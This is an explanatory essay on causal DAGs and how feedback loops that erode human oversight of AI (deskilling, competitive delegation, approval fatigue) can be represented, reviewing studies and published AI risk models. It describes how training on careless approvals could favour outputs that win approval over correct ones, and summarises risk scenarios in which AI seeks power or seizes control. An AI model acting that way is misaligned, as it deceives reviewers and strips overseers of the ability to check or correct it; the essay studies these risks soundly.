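# Representing feedback loops of AI oversight erosion in acyclic causal graphs

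## What is a causal graph, and why may it contain no loops?

A causal graph is a diagram of what affects what. Each point stands for a variable, and an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. Researchers in epidemiology, economics and computer science use these graphs to work out what would happen if somebody changed one part of a system. The standard version is the directed acyclic graph, or causal DAG, in which each arrow points one way and no path along the arrows leads back to where it began.

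The rule against loops makes a common worry about AI hard to represent. Oversight erosion is a lasting decline in people's ability or willingness to check, correct or stop AI systems, and it is often described as circular. An organisation hands more work to AI without a person doing it or fully checking it (delegation). Its reviewers get less practice and lose skill (deskilling). With fewer people able to check the work, the organisation delegates still more. Competitive pressure, the disadvantage of overseeing AI more carefully than one's rivals do, also increases delegation. A feedback loop is a chain of causes that returns to its starting variable. This one is reinforcing, because it amplifies a change, whereas a balancing loop, such as a thermostat's, dampens it. Representing the loop in a DAG requires dropping an arrow or redefining the variables.

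### Variables, arrows and equations

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) introduces the machinery with a gas grill. The knob, the flame and the meat each have settings from 0 to 3, and three equations connect them:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

Each line is a structural equation, with an effect on the left and its direct causes, or parents, on the right. The graph has an arrow from each variable on the right to the variable on the left. The equals sign assigns the value of the right side to the variable on the left, and not the reverse. For example, a higher flame cooks the meat more, but cooking the meat does not raise the flame. Some variables, such as whether anybody pressed the igniter, have no equation. These variables are called exogenous, and their values come from outside the model.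 If someone connects the gas, turns the knob to 3, presses the igniter and puts the meat on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

Most systems are less tidy than a grill, so the general form adds an outside influence U to each equation, standing for everything the modeller left out:

X = f(parents of X, U)

A structural causal model (SCM) is a set of such equations, one per variable, together with a probability distribution for the outside influences. This definition does not rule out loops. *Theoretical Aspects of Cyclic Structural Causal Models* (Bongers, Peters and colleagues, 2016) defines SCMs without requiring acyclicity and treats the loop-free ones as a special case.

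### Observing a value and setting it

Suppose the flame is low. Someone who observes this, and knows that the gas is connected and the igniter works, can infer that the knob is at 1. Someone who produced the low flame with kerosene and a match learns nothing about the knob. Causal modellers write the second case as do(Flame = 1). The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with the fixed value x and leaves the other equations unchanged. After do(Flame = 1), the meat comes out rare, while the gas level stays at 3. On the graph, the intervention deletes every arrow into Flame.

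The distinction between observing a variable and setting it matters most when two variables share a cause. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, use the example of a job-training programme, where motivated people are more likely to enrol and more likely to find work whether they enrol or not. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose half the population is motivated, and three quarters of the motivated enrol, compared with one quarter of the rest. With training, 80% of the motivated and 40% of the rest find work; without it, 70% and 30% do. Training therefore adds ten points for everybody. But comparing those who enrolled with those who did not gives 70% employed against 40%, a gap of thirty points, because the first group contains three times as many motivated people. If the whole population were made to enrol, 60% would find work, compared with 50% if nobody were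 allowed to.

### How local pieces make one distribution

A Bayesian network is a DAG with a probability table (or distribution) for each variable given its parents. Take, as an illustration, competitive pressure C, delegation D and reviewer skill S, and for now only the arrows C → D → S. The probability of any combination of values is the product of the three local pieces:

P(C, D, S) = P(C) × P(D | C) × P(S | D)

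For every DAG, the joint distribution factorises into the product of each variable's probability given its parents. Ni (2026) derives this factorisation in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* from an acyclic SCM whose outside influences are independent of one another. With it, a chain of ten yes-or-no variables needs 19 numbers, whereas an unrestricted table for all ten needs 1,023. Different people can also estimate the tables for different variables from different studies and still combine them into one consistent joint distribution.

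We can show that the product adds up to 1 by summing over one variable at a time, starting with S, which has no arrows out. For any given value of D, the entries of P(S | D) sum to 1, so summing over S replaces that factor with 1. D then has no arrows out, so its factor drops out the same way, followed by C's. Each step needs a variable with no arrows to the variables that remain, and a graph without loops always has one.

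An intervention deletes one factor. Under do(D = d) nobody's competitive pressure determines delegation any more, so P(D | C) drops out:

P(C, S | do(D = d)) = P(C) × P(S | D = d)

*Causal Structure Learning* (2017) lists three names for this rule, each from a different literature: the g-formula, the manipulated density and the truncated factorisation. In the job-training case, the rule deletes the factor for the probability of enrolling given motivation, so half the people are motivated when enrolment is ordered, which is not true of the groups an observer compares.

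### What acyclicity buys

If a graph has no loops, its variables can always be ordered so that each comes after its parents. Given the outside influences, we can then solve the equations one at a time in that order, and every variable gets exactly one value. The same ordering still works after an intervention, because interventions only remove arrows, and removing arrows never creates a loop. If a graph has loops, Bongers and colleagues warn, the equations may have no solution or several, and a model that has exactly one solution can lose it after an intervention.

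Acyclicity also lets a reader find independences from the graph, using a rule called d-separation. Two variables are independent, given the variables already observed, if every path between them is blocked, where a path can follow arrows in either direction. In a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), observing the middle variable blocks the path. A collider (A → B ← C) blocks the path unless B, or anything downstream of B, is observed. For example, if firms delegate heavily either because rivals press them or because their reviewers are weak, and the two causes are unrelated, then among firms that delegate heavily, learning that one faces no pressure makes it more likely that its reviewers are weak.

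If the observed variables block every path between two variables, the two are independent given what has been observed. *An Efficient Algorithm for Computing Interventional Distributions in Latent Variable Causal Models* (2012) states that a distribution factorises along a DAG, as the product rule requires, if and only if it satisfies all the independences that d-separation yields. So the graph implies independences that data can refute. In C → D → S, competitive pressure should carry no further information about skill once delegation is known. Adding the return arrow S → D removes this prediction, because D is then also a collider between C and S.

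*Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs* (Kalinin, 2026) calls the ban on loops "load-bearing" and says four things depend on it: d-separation, the factorisation, the solving order and the surgery that do(X = x) performs on the graph. The claim about surgery seems overstated. *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (Pearl, 2014) holds that the basic principles of intervention also apply to graphs with loops, though some of the computations get harder. The surgery deletes the arrows into X, which even breaks every loop that passes through X. Acyclicity adds the guarantee that the altered equations still have exactly one solution.

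### Where the product rule fails

The factorisation breaks in the smallest possible loop. Let X = 1 mean that an organisation delegates heavily and Y = 1 that its reviewers have lost their skill, and let each influence the other. As an illustration, each variable equals 1 with probability 0.9 if the other is 1, and with probability 0.1 if the other is 0. Multiplying the two tables gives:

| X | Y | Probability of X given Y | Probability of Y given X | Product |
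|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The products add up to 1.64, but the probabilities of all possible cases must add up to 1, so the products are not a probability distribution. The summing argument from the DAG case does not apply here, because X and Y each appear in both tables and neither comes last.

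The extra 0.64 is the product of the loop's two influences, 0.8 × 0.8. The influence of Y on X is the probability that X = 1 when Y = 1, minus the probability that X = 1 when Y = 0, and the influence of X on Y is defined the same way. Algebra shows that for any two yes-or-no variables in a loop, the total is 1 plus the product of these influences. If either influence is zero, there is no loop and the total is 1. The difference between the total and 1 therefore measures the feedback that the product rule cannot handle. The total is above 1 for a reinforcing loop and below 1 for a balancing loop.

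Dividing everything by 1.64 makes the total 1, but the result no longer matches the tables, since the probability of X = 1 given Y = 1 becomes 0.81/0.82, or about 0.99, when it should be 0.9. Exactly one joint distribution fits both tables, with probability 0.45 for each of the two matching cases and 0.05 for each of the others. Finding it requires solving equations, as *On the Foundations of Cycles in Bayesian Networks* (Baier, Dubslaff and colleagues, 2023) does for loops of this kind. With other tables, there may be no distribution that fits, as when X always copies Y while Y always does the opposite of X, or infinitely many, as when each copies the other.

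Drawing only one of the example's arrows gives a DAG that fits the data but predicts the wrong effect of an intervention. The DAG X → Y, with X = 1 half the time and the same table for Y, reproduces the 0.45 and 0.05 exactly, so no amount of passive observation would reveal the missing arrow. If somebody restores the reviewers' skill, do(Y = 0), the probability of heavy delegation stays at 0.5 in the DAG because no arrow runs from Y to X. Under the loop's own table for X, it falls to 0.1.

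### No loops in the world, or none in the notation?

"Causal graphs have no loops" can mean that the world contains no causal loops, or that one particular notation cannot represent them. There is a decent case for the claim about the world if time is divided finely enough. Delegation this quarter affects skill next quarter, which affects delegation the quarter after, and nothing changes its own past. Kalinin takes this view of physical systems in which influence needs time to travel, and treats loops drawn at a single instant as "artifacts of suppressed time". He still regards feedback as real, in thermostats and in populations of predators and prey, and he accepts cyclic models as legitimate descriptions at a coarser level. "Delegation" and "skill" are descriptions at that coarser level, since each covers months or years, during which each can affect the other.

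Acyclic causal graphs contain no loops by definition, but this doesn't show that the systems they represent have none. Acyclicity is usually an assumption. Mooij (2020), in *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles*, observes that much of the work on learning causal graphs from data relies on this assumption, although feedback plays an important part in many complex systems.

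Economists were writing mutually dependent equations long before DAGs became standard. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo opened *The Statistical Implications of a System of Simultaneous Equations* (1943) with the case of a demand curve and a supply curve that hold at the same time. Pearl restates the core of that article with two equations:

y = ax + e₁
x = by + e₂

Here x depends on y and y on x, with e₁ and e₂ as the outside influences. Haavelmo saw that the slope an observer would measure differs from a. If a and b are both 0.5 and the outside influences are independent with equal variance, a regression of y on x gives a slope of 0.8. A government that controlled x would find a slope of 0.5, which is a. To calculate the effect of such a policy, Haavelmo changed the one equation that the government would override and kept the rest. In 1960 Robert Strotz and Herman Wold turned this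 into "wiping out" the equation. In the 1990s it became the deletion of arrows from a graph, so the do-operator now used on DAGs descends from a model with a loop.

At a 1954 meeting in Uppsala, Wold defended recursive (loop-free) models against Haavelmo. He complained that the causal rationale of interdependent models, in which variables affect each other, remained "as obscure as ever", according to the editors' foreword to Haavelmo's *Structural Models and Econometrics* (2015). The complaint has some force, since a system of equations with no solution, or with several, gives no clear answer to a causal question. But even if such models are unusable, prices and quantities may still affect each other. Heckman and Pinto (2013), in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, write that DAGs in general cannot handle simultaneous causation, while Haavelmo's own approach extends to it. If a DAG of AI risk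 has no arrow from reviewer skill back to delegation, a reader can't tell from the graph whether its author had evidence that the effect is absent or left the arrow out only because it would create a loop.

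## Which loops are said to erode human oversight of AI, and how good is the evidence?

The graph needs an arrow from reviewer skill back to delegation only if skill affects delegation, which is an empirical question. The basic loop exists if delegation lowers skill and lower skill raises delegation. Competition adds two more effects, because pressure from rivals leads an organisation to delegate, and its delegation then puts pressure on those rivals. Researchers have run experiments on how AI use affects skill, but they have paid less attention to whether lower skill raises delegation. The case for the competitive effects rests mostly on argument.

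The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, an opinion article, illustrates the basic loop with a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing any, and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out. The story is plausible, but the article has no data on lawyers.

### Does delegation cost people their skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. The AI then ran only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations unaided. They found at least one adenoma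 in 28.4% of 795 unaided examinations in the three months before the centres introduced the AI, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the estimate.

Losing a fifth of their detection rate in three months would be fast for doctors with an average of 27.6 years' experience, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors were probably busier and may have been seeing different patients.

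Another figure from the same study makes this worry harder to dismiss. In the second period the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is below their unaided rate before AI was introduced. The gap is small enough that it could be due to chance. But this kind of AI raised detection in randomised trials, so the rate should have risen above its old level if nothing else had changed. Budzyń and colleagues offer another explanation that also fits the figures. If regular use of AI makes doctors worse without it, then the trials compared AI with weakened doctors and exaggerated its benefit.

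It's also unclear whether the doctors lost skill or only made less effort. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people who get used to decision support become less motivated and less focused when they work without it. A lasting drop in effort would still count as oversight erosion, but motivation might return much faster than skill.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The study closest to a replication, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), did not find the effect. It followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped. It counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so only its changes over time are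 comparable with the Polish figures, not its levels.

| Study | Doctors | Unaided detection before AI | Unaided detection later | When the later test took place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | While AI was in use on other days |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After AI use ended |
| Pedersen and colleagues | 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After AI use ended |

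Of the six experienced Norwegian doctors, three got worse and three got better. The confidence interval for this group runs from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise, so the study could have missed a modest loss. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and that the loss may fade once doctors stop using AI.

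*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), a study registered in Japan, casts some doubt on that explanation. It tracked detection over three years in 4,712 matched patients at a single centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who had started with high detection rates improved. But three years is long enough for doctors to improve through ordinary practice, which could hide a loss of skill. AI may even help trainees. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than conventionally trained ones, although the retrospective comparison covered only six people.

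Randomised evidence is better on the related question of whether people who use AI learn a skill in the first place. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 software developers two short tasks in a programming library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request, and everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to *AI assistance coding skills*, an account of the study by Anthropic, the AI company where Shen and Tamkin did the work. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be chance. The gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether somebody can tell that code is wrong and why, as reviewers of AI-written code must.

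Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how participants used the assistant. Four who had the AI write everything averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%, about as high as the group without AI. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the seven may already have been more skilled or more motivated. They also took the quiz within minutes of finishing the task, so the study doesn't show whether the gap would have lasted.

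Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, distinguishes the use of existing skills from the formation of new ones. Most of the experiments concern formation, and their results are mixed. In a trial with about a thousand high-school students, Bastani and colleagues found that an ordinary GPT-4 tutor improved performance on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores in a later exam without AI by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of answers improved practice performance by 127%, with no detectable loss in the exam. Liu and colleagues, in trials with 1,222 participants, found that AI help lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations. Contractor and Reyes found a gain of 0.27 standard deviations among 211 people, and most of the gain persisted a week later.

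Fan concludes that existing measurement can't determine whether AI erodes skill formation across a whole population, and that seems right. Larger field datasets don't settle the question either. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) reports a shift in practice style between cohorts that is consistent with AI use, but states that its field tests establish something "narrower than AI causation".

Experiments support the arrow from delegation to skill for learners, at least where the AI supplies answers. For experts, the only support is one contested observational study. The evidence on experts seems more relevant to the people who review AI's work today, most of whom learned their trade without it, but the evidence on learners will matter more as people who learned with AI replace them. Fan also cites early findings that firms adopting AI hire fewer juniors, which could leave an organisation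 without skilled reviewers even if no individual loses a skill.

### Do less skilled people delegate more?

Evidence for the return arrow, from lower skill to more delegation, is weaker. Shen and Tamkin cite two studies. In a semester-long observational study by Poitras and colleagues, students with weaker coding skills were more likely to ask AI for help. In a study by Prasad and colleagues, upper-year students asked an AI only a few questions at the start of their work. Both findings are in the direction the loop requires, but weak students differ from strong ones in more than skill, and neither study changed students' skill to test whether their delegation changed as a result.

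There is an economic reason to expect the effect. Shen and Tamkin report that AI tends to help less skilled workers most in call-centre work, consulting, legal questions and writing, so these workers lose more without it. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, AI raised detection among the less experienced doctors from 31.9% to 39.5% and made no clear difference to the experienced ones. But experience is a poor measure of skill in this trial, because the less experienced doctors had the higher detection rate in every phase.

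Much of the literature on weak oversight concerns people who are tired or passive. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review work on "approval fatigue", in which AI agents carrying out multi-step tasks keep asking for permission and users stop paying attention to what they approve. Even experienced developers who supervise coding agents tend to trust that an agent will follow its stated plan and that code is correct if it passes its tests. The World Economic Forum article describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots had error rates of around 55%, although the information they needed to catch the automation's mistake was available.

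These findings don't support the return arrow in the deskilling loop, from lower skill to further delegation. Delegation reduces a passive reviewer's attention, so the reviewer checks less because a machine is doing the work, whatever their skill. A break or a change of shift may undo this. Citing tired reviewers as evidence that lower skill causes further delegation counts the effect of delegation twice.

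Fatigue still affects oversight, but how much is uncertain. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls it crucial to establish how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee without excessive fatigue. Any graph that includes reviewers' attention would require that number.

### Does competition weaken oversight?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that companies with strict human oversight would probably fall behind those that hand substantial control to AI, perhaps until they could no longer compete. AI systems don't get tired, and a company can copy them for the price of computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers also face taxes and safety rules for human labour that have few equivalents for AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist the pressure to delegate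 to lose out to those who don't. This gives the arrow from delegation back to competitive pressure, because holding out becomes harder as more firms delegate. They do not measure the effect in either direction.

Productivity studies don't fill the gap, because they measure how much output firms lose by not using AI, not how much they lose by checking its work carefully. Cui and colleagues, whom Shen and Tamkin cite, found that AI code completion raised developers' output at major software companies by 26.8%. A firm that banned the tool would give up that gain, while one that used it and checked its code carefully would give up only part of it. Rivals would put little pressure on the firm to check less if careful checking reduced output by 2%, but a lot if it took away most of the gain.

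The cost of oversight surely varies with the kind of work. Tomašev and colleagues observe that software can check a mathematical proof automatically, while open-ended research needs expensive human oversight. We should expect competition to damage oversight most in work like open-ended research. Race models, which treat developers as players in a game, start from an assumed cost and are used to work out its consequences.

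A developer's statement that it loosened a check because its rivals had done so would be more direct evidence, but it would show only that the pressure exists, not how strong it is. Companies also have reason to blame competitors for decisions they wanted to make anyway.

Kulveit and colleagues describe another loop, driven by expectations. Firms and workers who expect AI to take over a task stop investing in the human skill, and the resulting shortage of skilled people makes the takeover more likely. In this loop, skill falls before anyone delegates the task, so a graph whose only arrow into skill comes from delegation would wrongly predict that holding delegation fixed protects skill.

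### When approvals become training signals

Mitchell and colleagues add a loop that passes through the AI systems themselves. Developers commonly train models on human feedback, and they often judge deployed agents by how many tasks the agents complete and how often users object. A tired reviewer might approve a plan because it reads well, even though an alert reviewer might study the same plan and reject it. If the developer counts that approval as a success, training favours whatever gets tired people to approve, such as confident summaries and plans simple enough to skim. The next version of the system is then harder to check attentively, reviewers approve even more readily, and the training signal gets worse. This can happen without any developer intending it, wherever models are trained to win approval and approval no longer depends on whether the work was right.

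Mitchell and colleagues call this a "potential" loop and cite evidence for parts of it. Users prefer models that flatter them more, and trust them more. Users also give good ratings to conversations in which their beliefs or actions drift away from reality. Neither finding shows that training on approvals has made a system harder to oversee.

The loop depends on the arrow from users' approvals to training. Developers can weaken that arrow by training on results that software can check, or on feedback from other AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues mention the shift towards AI feedback but see it as a problem, because it makes human feedback a less reliable corrective. Their concern is reasonable, but the shift also reduces the harm from careless approvals.

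Unlike deskilling, this loop crosses organisations. If a developer trains one model on approvals from thousands of firms, careless reviewers at some firms shape the model that a firm with careful reviewers gets. The model's persuasiveness is an outside influence in a graph of that firm alone, since the firm's own approvals barely affect it, but it is part of a loop in a graph of the whole industry.

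### Gradual disempowerment and its critics

The main argument of Kulveit and colleagues is about society as a whole, and the loss of reviewers' skill is a small part of it. Economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems have needed human labour and thought to function. If AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and losses in one area spread to others. Companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to shape policy in ways that let them profit more. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages. Kulveit and colleagues think such loops could permanently disempower humanity without any AI system seizing power.

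None of the figures in the paper shows the process under way. Labour's share of US GDP, for example, has stayed around 60% for over a century, through mechanisation and computing. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier machines took over narrow tasks and let people move to more complex ones, while AI may compete with people at nearly all cognitive work. They may well be right, but their argument then depends on a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which past labour statistics cannot confirm or refute.

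Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that all the feedback in this scenario is reinforcing, and makes the same complaint about a similar scenario by Kasirzadeh. In both, society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Jedlička lists social mechanisms that could slow, redirect or reverse the slide:

- **Interpretation.** People respond to what they believe about AI, as depositors can ruin a sound bank by believing that it will fail. Fear of AI could provoke resistance before AI has done much harm.
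- **Mobilisation.** English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–1812, and American screenwriters demanded limits on AI in 2023. The workers whom AI threatens now are often skilled professionals, who may be better placed to organise.
- **Institutions.** The European Union, China and the United States regulate AI differently, so one uniform worldwide decline is unlikely.

Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in social life that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause, even if such AI never arrives.

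The criticism is partly fair. A model with only reinforcing loops will tend to predict runaway change, because it includes nothing that could stop it. But Kulveit and colleagues do discuss strikes, boycotts, votes and regulation. They argue that AI weakens these, because a union has less leverage when AI can do its members' work, and consumers have less when they hold a smaller share of the money. The disagreement is about how strong these balancing loops will remain as AI improves.

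Jedlička's historical cases don't settle that, because employers then still needed a lot of human labour. Jedlička also grants that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived, and that current protests are too small to halt AI's spread. Technological lock-in, another mechanism on Jedlička's list, could even help the other side, since a society organised around AI would find it hard to turn back.

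### Balancing loops inside an organisation

Balancing loops can also operate within a single firm or profession. Tomašev and colleagues report that people's trust in automation can fall quickly after an unexpected error, so a visible failure should reduce delegation. Incidents and warnings can also lead to rules. The European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised caution about deskilling in colonoscopy in 2019 and has since published a curriculum for using AI safely.

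Errors can prompt correction only if somebody notices them. A crash is obvious, but a missing contract clause may go unnoticed unless the reviewer is skilled enough to spot it. Deskilling can therefore weaken the loop that would correct it, and a model that gives this loop a fixed strength would overestimate how much correction subtle errors prompt.

Deliberate practice is another remedy. Pilots must regularly fly without autopilot, and the World Economic Forum article recommends a similar requirement for people who work with AI. But practice sessions form a balancing loop only if a fall in skill triggers them. A fixed rule of one unaided day a month may keep skill higher, but it doesn't respond to changes in skill, so in a causal graph it is an outside influence on skill.

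Mitchell and colleagues suggest closing the loop by planting known errors in an AI's output and sending reviewers who miss them for a break or retraining. They also propose that reviewers record their own judgement before seeing the AI's. The design of the AI tool can also help, as the hint-giving mathematics tutor suggests, and *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports that feedback prompting people to reflect on their own thinking leads them to hand less of it over to AI assistants.

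Such measures take time, so competitive pressure discourages them. Users may also dislike them. Mitchell and colleagues cite initial evidence that people prefer systems that do less to curb overreliance. But Pan and colleagues, whom Shen and Tamkin cite, found that some students hesitated on their own to use AI coding tools because they worried about becoming dependent.

### Has anyone measured a whole loop?

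None of these studies follows the same people from delegation to skill and back to delegation. Most measure one arrow over a short period. The programmers took their quiz within the hour, and the Polish comparison covered three months on either side of the AI's arrival. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026), which covers programming, divides its learning studies into those shorter than ten weeks and those lasting a semester. The colonoscopy studies in Norway and at the single centre ran for years, but they tracked detection, not how much doctors came to rely on the AI.

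Four of the programmers came closest to showing the loop. They began by asking the AI one or two questions, ended by handing over all the coding, and averaged 35% on the quiz. They may have delegated the second task because they had learned too little from the first, which would be a small example of the loop, or they may just have been in a hurry, since everyone had been told to work fast. *The Cognitive Divergence* (Eliav, 2026) proposes a "Delegation Feedback Loop", but as a hypothesis, and its estimate of a recent decline in human attention rests on assumed values.

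The effect of AI on Polish doctors multiplied by the effect of weak coding skills on students' use of AI wouldn't describe a loop that anybody is in. The estimates for these two arrows come from different studies and concern different people, skills and lengths of time.

A direct test would randomly give some reviewers AI for several months, measure everyone's unaided skill, and then let them all choose how much to delegate. A second experiment would retrain a random half of the reviewers and test whether they delegated less. Fan's proposed research programme would cover much of the first step by linking people's records of AI use to independent tests of what they can do without it.

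### A worked example with invented numbers

The following example uses invented numbers, because these studies don't supply the sizes of all four effects for any one group of people. It is an illustration for comparing methods and estimates nothing about real organisations. D, S and C again stand for delegation, reviewer skill and competitive pressure, but each is now a deviation from its starting level, so 0 means no change, and t counts time steps, say quarters of a year:

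D(t+1) = 0.5 C(t) − 0.6 S(t) + push

S(t+1) = −0.5 D(t)

C(t+1) = 0.4 D(t)

The push stands for any outside influence on delegation, such as a cheaper AI tool. S is negative when reviewers have less skill than before, and this loss of skill increases delegation, so S has a minus sign in the equation for D. The equation for C represents the rivals' whole response as one number.

Suppose a one-off push raises delegation by 1. A quarter later, skill is 0.5 below its starting level and competitive pressure is 0.4 above. A quarter after that, the lower skill adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 to delegation, and the higher pressure adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The loop gain is the share of a change that returns to its starting variable after passing round the loops. Here it is 0.5, of which deskilling contributes 0.3 and competition 0.2.

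Both loops are reinforcing, so Jedlička's objection also applies to the example. A balancing loop, such as a rule that cuts delegation when reviewers miss planted errors, would subtract from the 0.5. Skill (S) in the example depends only on delegation in the previous quarter, so it recovers one quarter after delegation returns to its earlier level, much as Pedersen and colleagues suggest the doctors' detection might. For a skill that takes years to rebuild, the equation for S would need another term to carry part of each quarter's loss into the next.

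## How do published models of AI risk deal with feedback?

Most published models of AI risk contain no feedback loops, because they are fault trees or Bayesian networks, in which influence runs only one way, towards the final harm. Several of the papers describe feedback in their text, but in the graph it usually becomes a single event, a fixed assumption or an unstated part of an expert's estimate.

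### Self-improvement as a single event

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, mapped how an AI far more intelligent than people could seize control and cause a global disaster. They used a fault tree, which starts from a bad outcome and works back through the events that could combine to cause it. They also included parts of an influence diagram, a Bayesian network with extra nodes for decisions.

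In Barrett and Baum's model, catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible, somebody builds a "seed" AI that can improve itself, attempts to contain the AI fail, people fail to give it safe goals, it fails to develop safe goals by itself, and nothing deters it from acting on its goals. Every node is true or false, and the model computes only whether a given combination of events ends in catastrophe. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many parameters too uncertain.

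The scenario depends on a reinforcing loop in which AI designs better AI, which then designs better AI still. The tree represents this loop as an event called "takeoff". It has six versions, since it can be fast or slow and can come from more hardware, faster hardware or better software. Separating fast from slow takeoff preserves one important fact about the loop, whether people have time to intervene. But a model of the loop would calculate its speed from how much each generation of AI improves the next, whereas in the tree the modeller has to supply the speed.

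Barrett and Baum's fault tree represents oversight as a decision. Review boards can influence whether anybody builds a seed AI and whether its developers try to contain it, but no arrows run from these events back to the boards. The user of the model therefore sets how strong a board is, and the model can't show it being weakened by a race between developers or a shortage of people who understand the research. Barrett and Baum describe their arrows as illustrative and expect others to add more. However, an arrow from AI development back to the strength of the boards would create a loop, which neither a fault tree nor an influence diagram allows.

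### Feedback inside an estimate

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) attached numbers to a simpler structure, a chain of six premises about the period up to 2070:

- It becomes feasible to build advanced AI that plans and pursues goals (65%).
- People have strong incentives to build and deploy it (80%).
- Building a safe version is much harder than building an unsafe one that people still want to deploy (40%).
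- Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do enormous damage (65%).
- This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power (40%).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95%).

Each probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all the premises are true, about 5%. Carlsmith later raised this estimate to over 10%.

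The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) had been mapping disagreements about AI risk as a large diagram of connected hypotheses, including some about how fast AI might improve itself. As part of this work, *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* (2023), by Sammy Martin, Lonnie Chrisman and Aryeh Englander, describes a version of Carlsmith's chain built in the modelling program Analytica. The model calculates the probability of catastrophe from different people's estimates, so that users can see which premises they disagree about. The premises still run forward from feasibility to catastrophe.

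Carlsmith's report notes that if AI systems misbehave visibly, people may fix them, restrict them or stop deploying them, while competition may push the other way. The calculation includes the net effect of this feedback mostly in the 40% probability for the fifth premise.

The probability that several events all happen is always the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on, so the multiplication is valid even if the events come from a system full of feedback loops. Feedback makes it harder to estimate what a policy would change. A law requiring companies to report every serious AI incident would probably help people correct dangerous systems, which lowers the fifth probability, but it would also affect what companies build and deploy, which changes the second and fourth. Carlsmith's chain has no separate variable for correction, so the user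 would have to re-estimate each of these numbers by hand.

### Networks for AI-assisted cyberattacks

More recent models cover much narrower risks in much more detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a general method. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states.

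Each attack has its own Bayesian network, with nodes for the number of attackers, how often each one tries in a year, how likely each step is to succeed and how much damage a successful attack does. Multiplying these gives the expected damage per year. AI affects them through a node at the top, which records the hardest task an AI system can solve on a test of hacking skill. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated how the other nodes would change as that task gets harder, but only for one of the nine attacks, since each expert had to make about 50 estimates. Language models playing the part of experts made the estimates for the other eight. In seven of the nine networks, expected damage was higher with the AI of late 2025 than without AI, though Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

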